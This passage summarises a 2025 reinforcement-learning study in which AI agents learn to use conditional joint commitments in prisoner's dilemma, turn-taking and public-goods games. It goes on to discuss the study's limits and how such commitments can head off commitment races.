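Conditional commitments can prevent some failures if both sides can use them. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could learn to use them through reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment enforces the plan if every agent commits; otherwise, they all choose their actions independently.

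During training, each of Zhu and colleagues' agents takes into account how its proposal changes the chance that the others will commit. In one version, agents have access to each other's decision rules, and in another they estimate them. The agents don't have to read each other's code, unlike the programs in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model. Zhu and colleagues also tried penalising proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without a joint plan.

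The first test was a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. Agents that trained independently with a standard method and had no way to commit learned to defect, as did agents that could offer to transfer rewards to each other. The agents that had to estimate each other's decision rules also learned to cooperate, though their behaviour fluctuated more before it settled.

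In a second game, two agents moved along a line, and each could gain by moving towards the other's starting point, but the other would lose more than the mover gained. Agents with joint commitments gradually learned to stay out of each other's way, while agents using the other methods did not cooperate reliably.

A third game is closer to a dispute over who should give way. In each step, one agent can lose 1 so that the other gains 2, but both get 0 if neither or both make this sacrifice. An agent that looks only at the current step will never sacrifice. When the agents could commit to plans covering several steps, they learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per step. This resembles the alternation that Lau and Mui derived for the battle of the sexes, but here the agents had a device that held them to the plan.

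Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents that could contribute to a shared pool or benefit from others' contributions. With the penalty for harmful proposals, most agents learned to contribute, and they accepted more than 99 percent of joint plans even in the largest group.

The agents had good reason to accept these plans because cooperating or taking turns left each of them better off than acting alone. The 3/1 game would be harder. If each agent proposed its own plug, the joint plan would give both of them 0, and they would have to choose independently. If both proposed A's plug, B would get 1 from the plan. B should commit if it would otherwise expect 0.75 from the mixed equilibrium, but not if it expected A to give way. So the agents would still have to settle whose expectation was right.

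The experiments also did not include agents with a private cost to lie about. Each set of agents trained together on one game, so the results do not show how they would treat unfamiliar opponents with different standards of fairness. The results do not show how language models would bargain either, because these agents learned from game rewards and did not negotiate in words.

The system also prevents agents from starting a commitment race by binding themselves alone, because a commitment takes effect only if everyone accepts the whole plan. An agent that proposes its favourite option first does not constrain the others, and two incompatible demands cannot both become binding. The experiments show that agents can learn to use such a system when they have no other way to commit. The experiments do not test whether an agent that could bind itself beforehand would wait for a joint plan.
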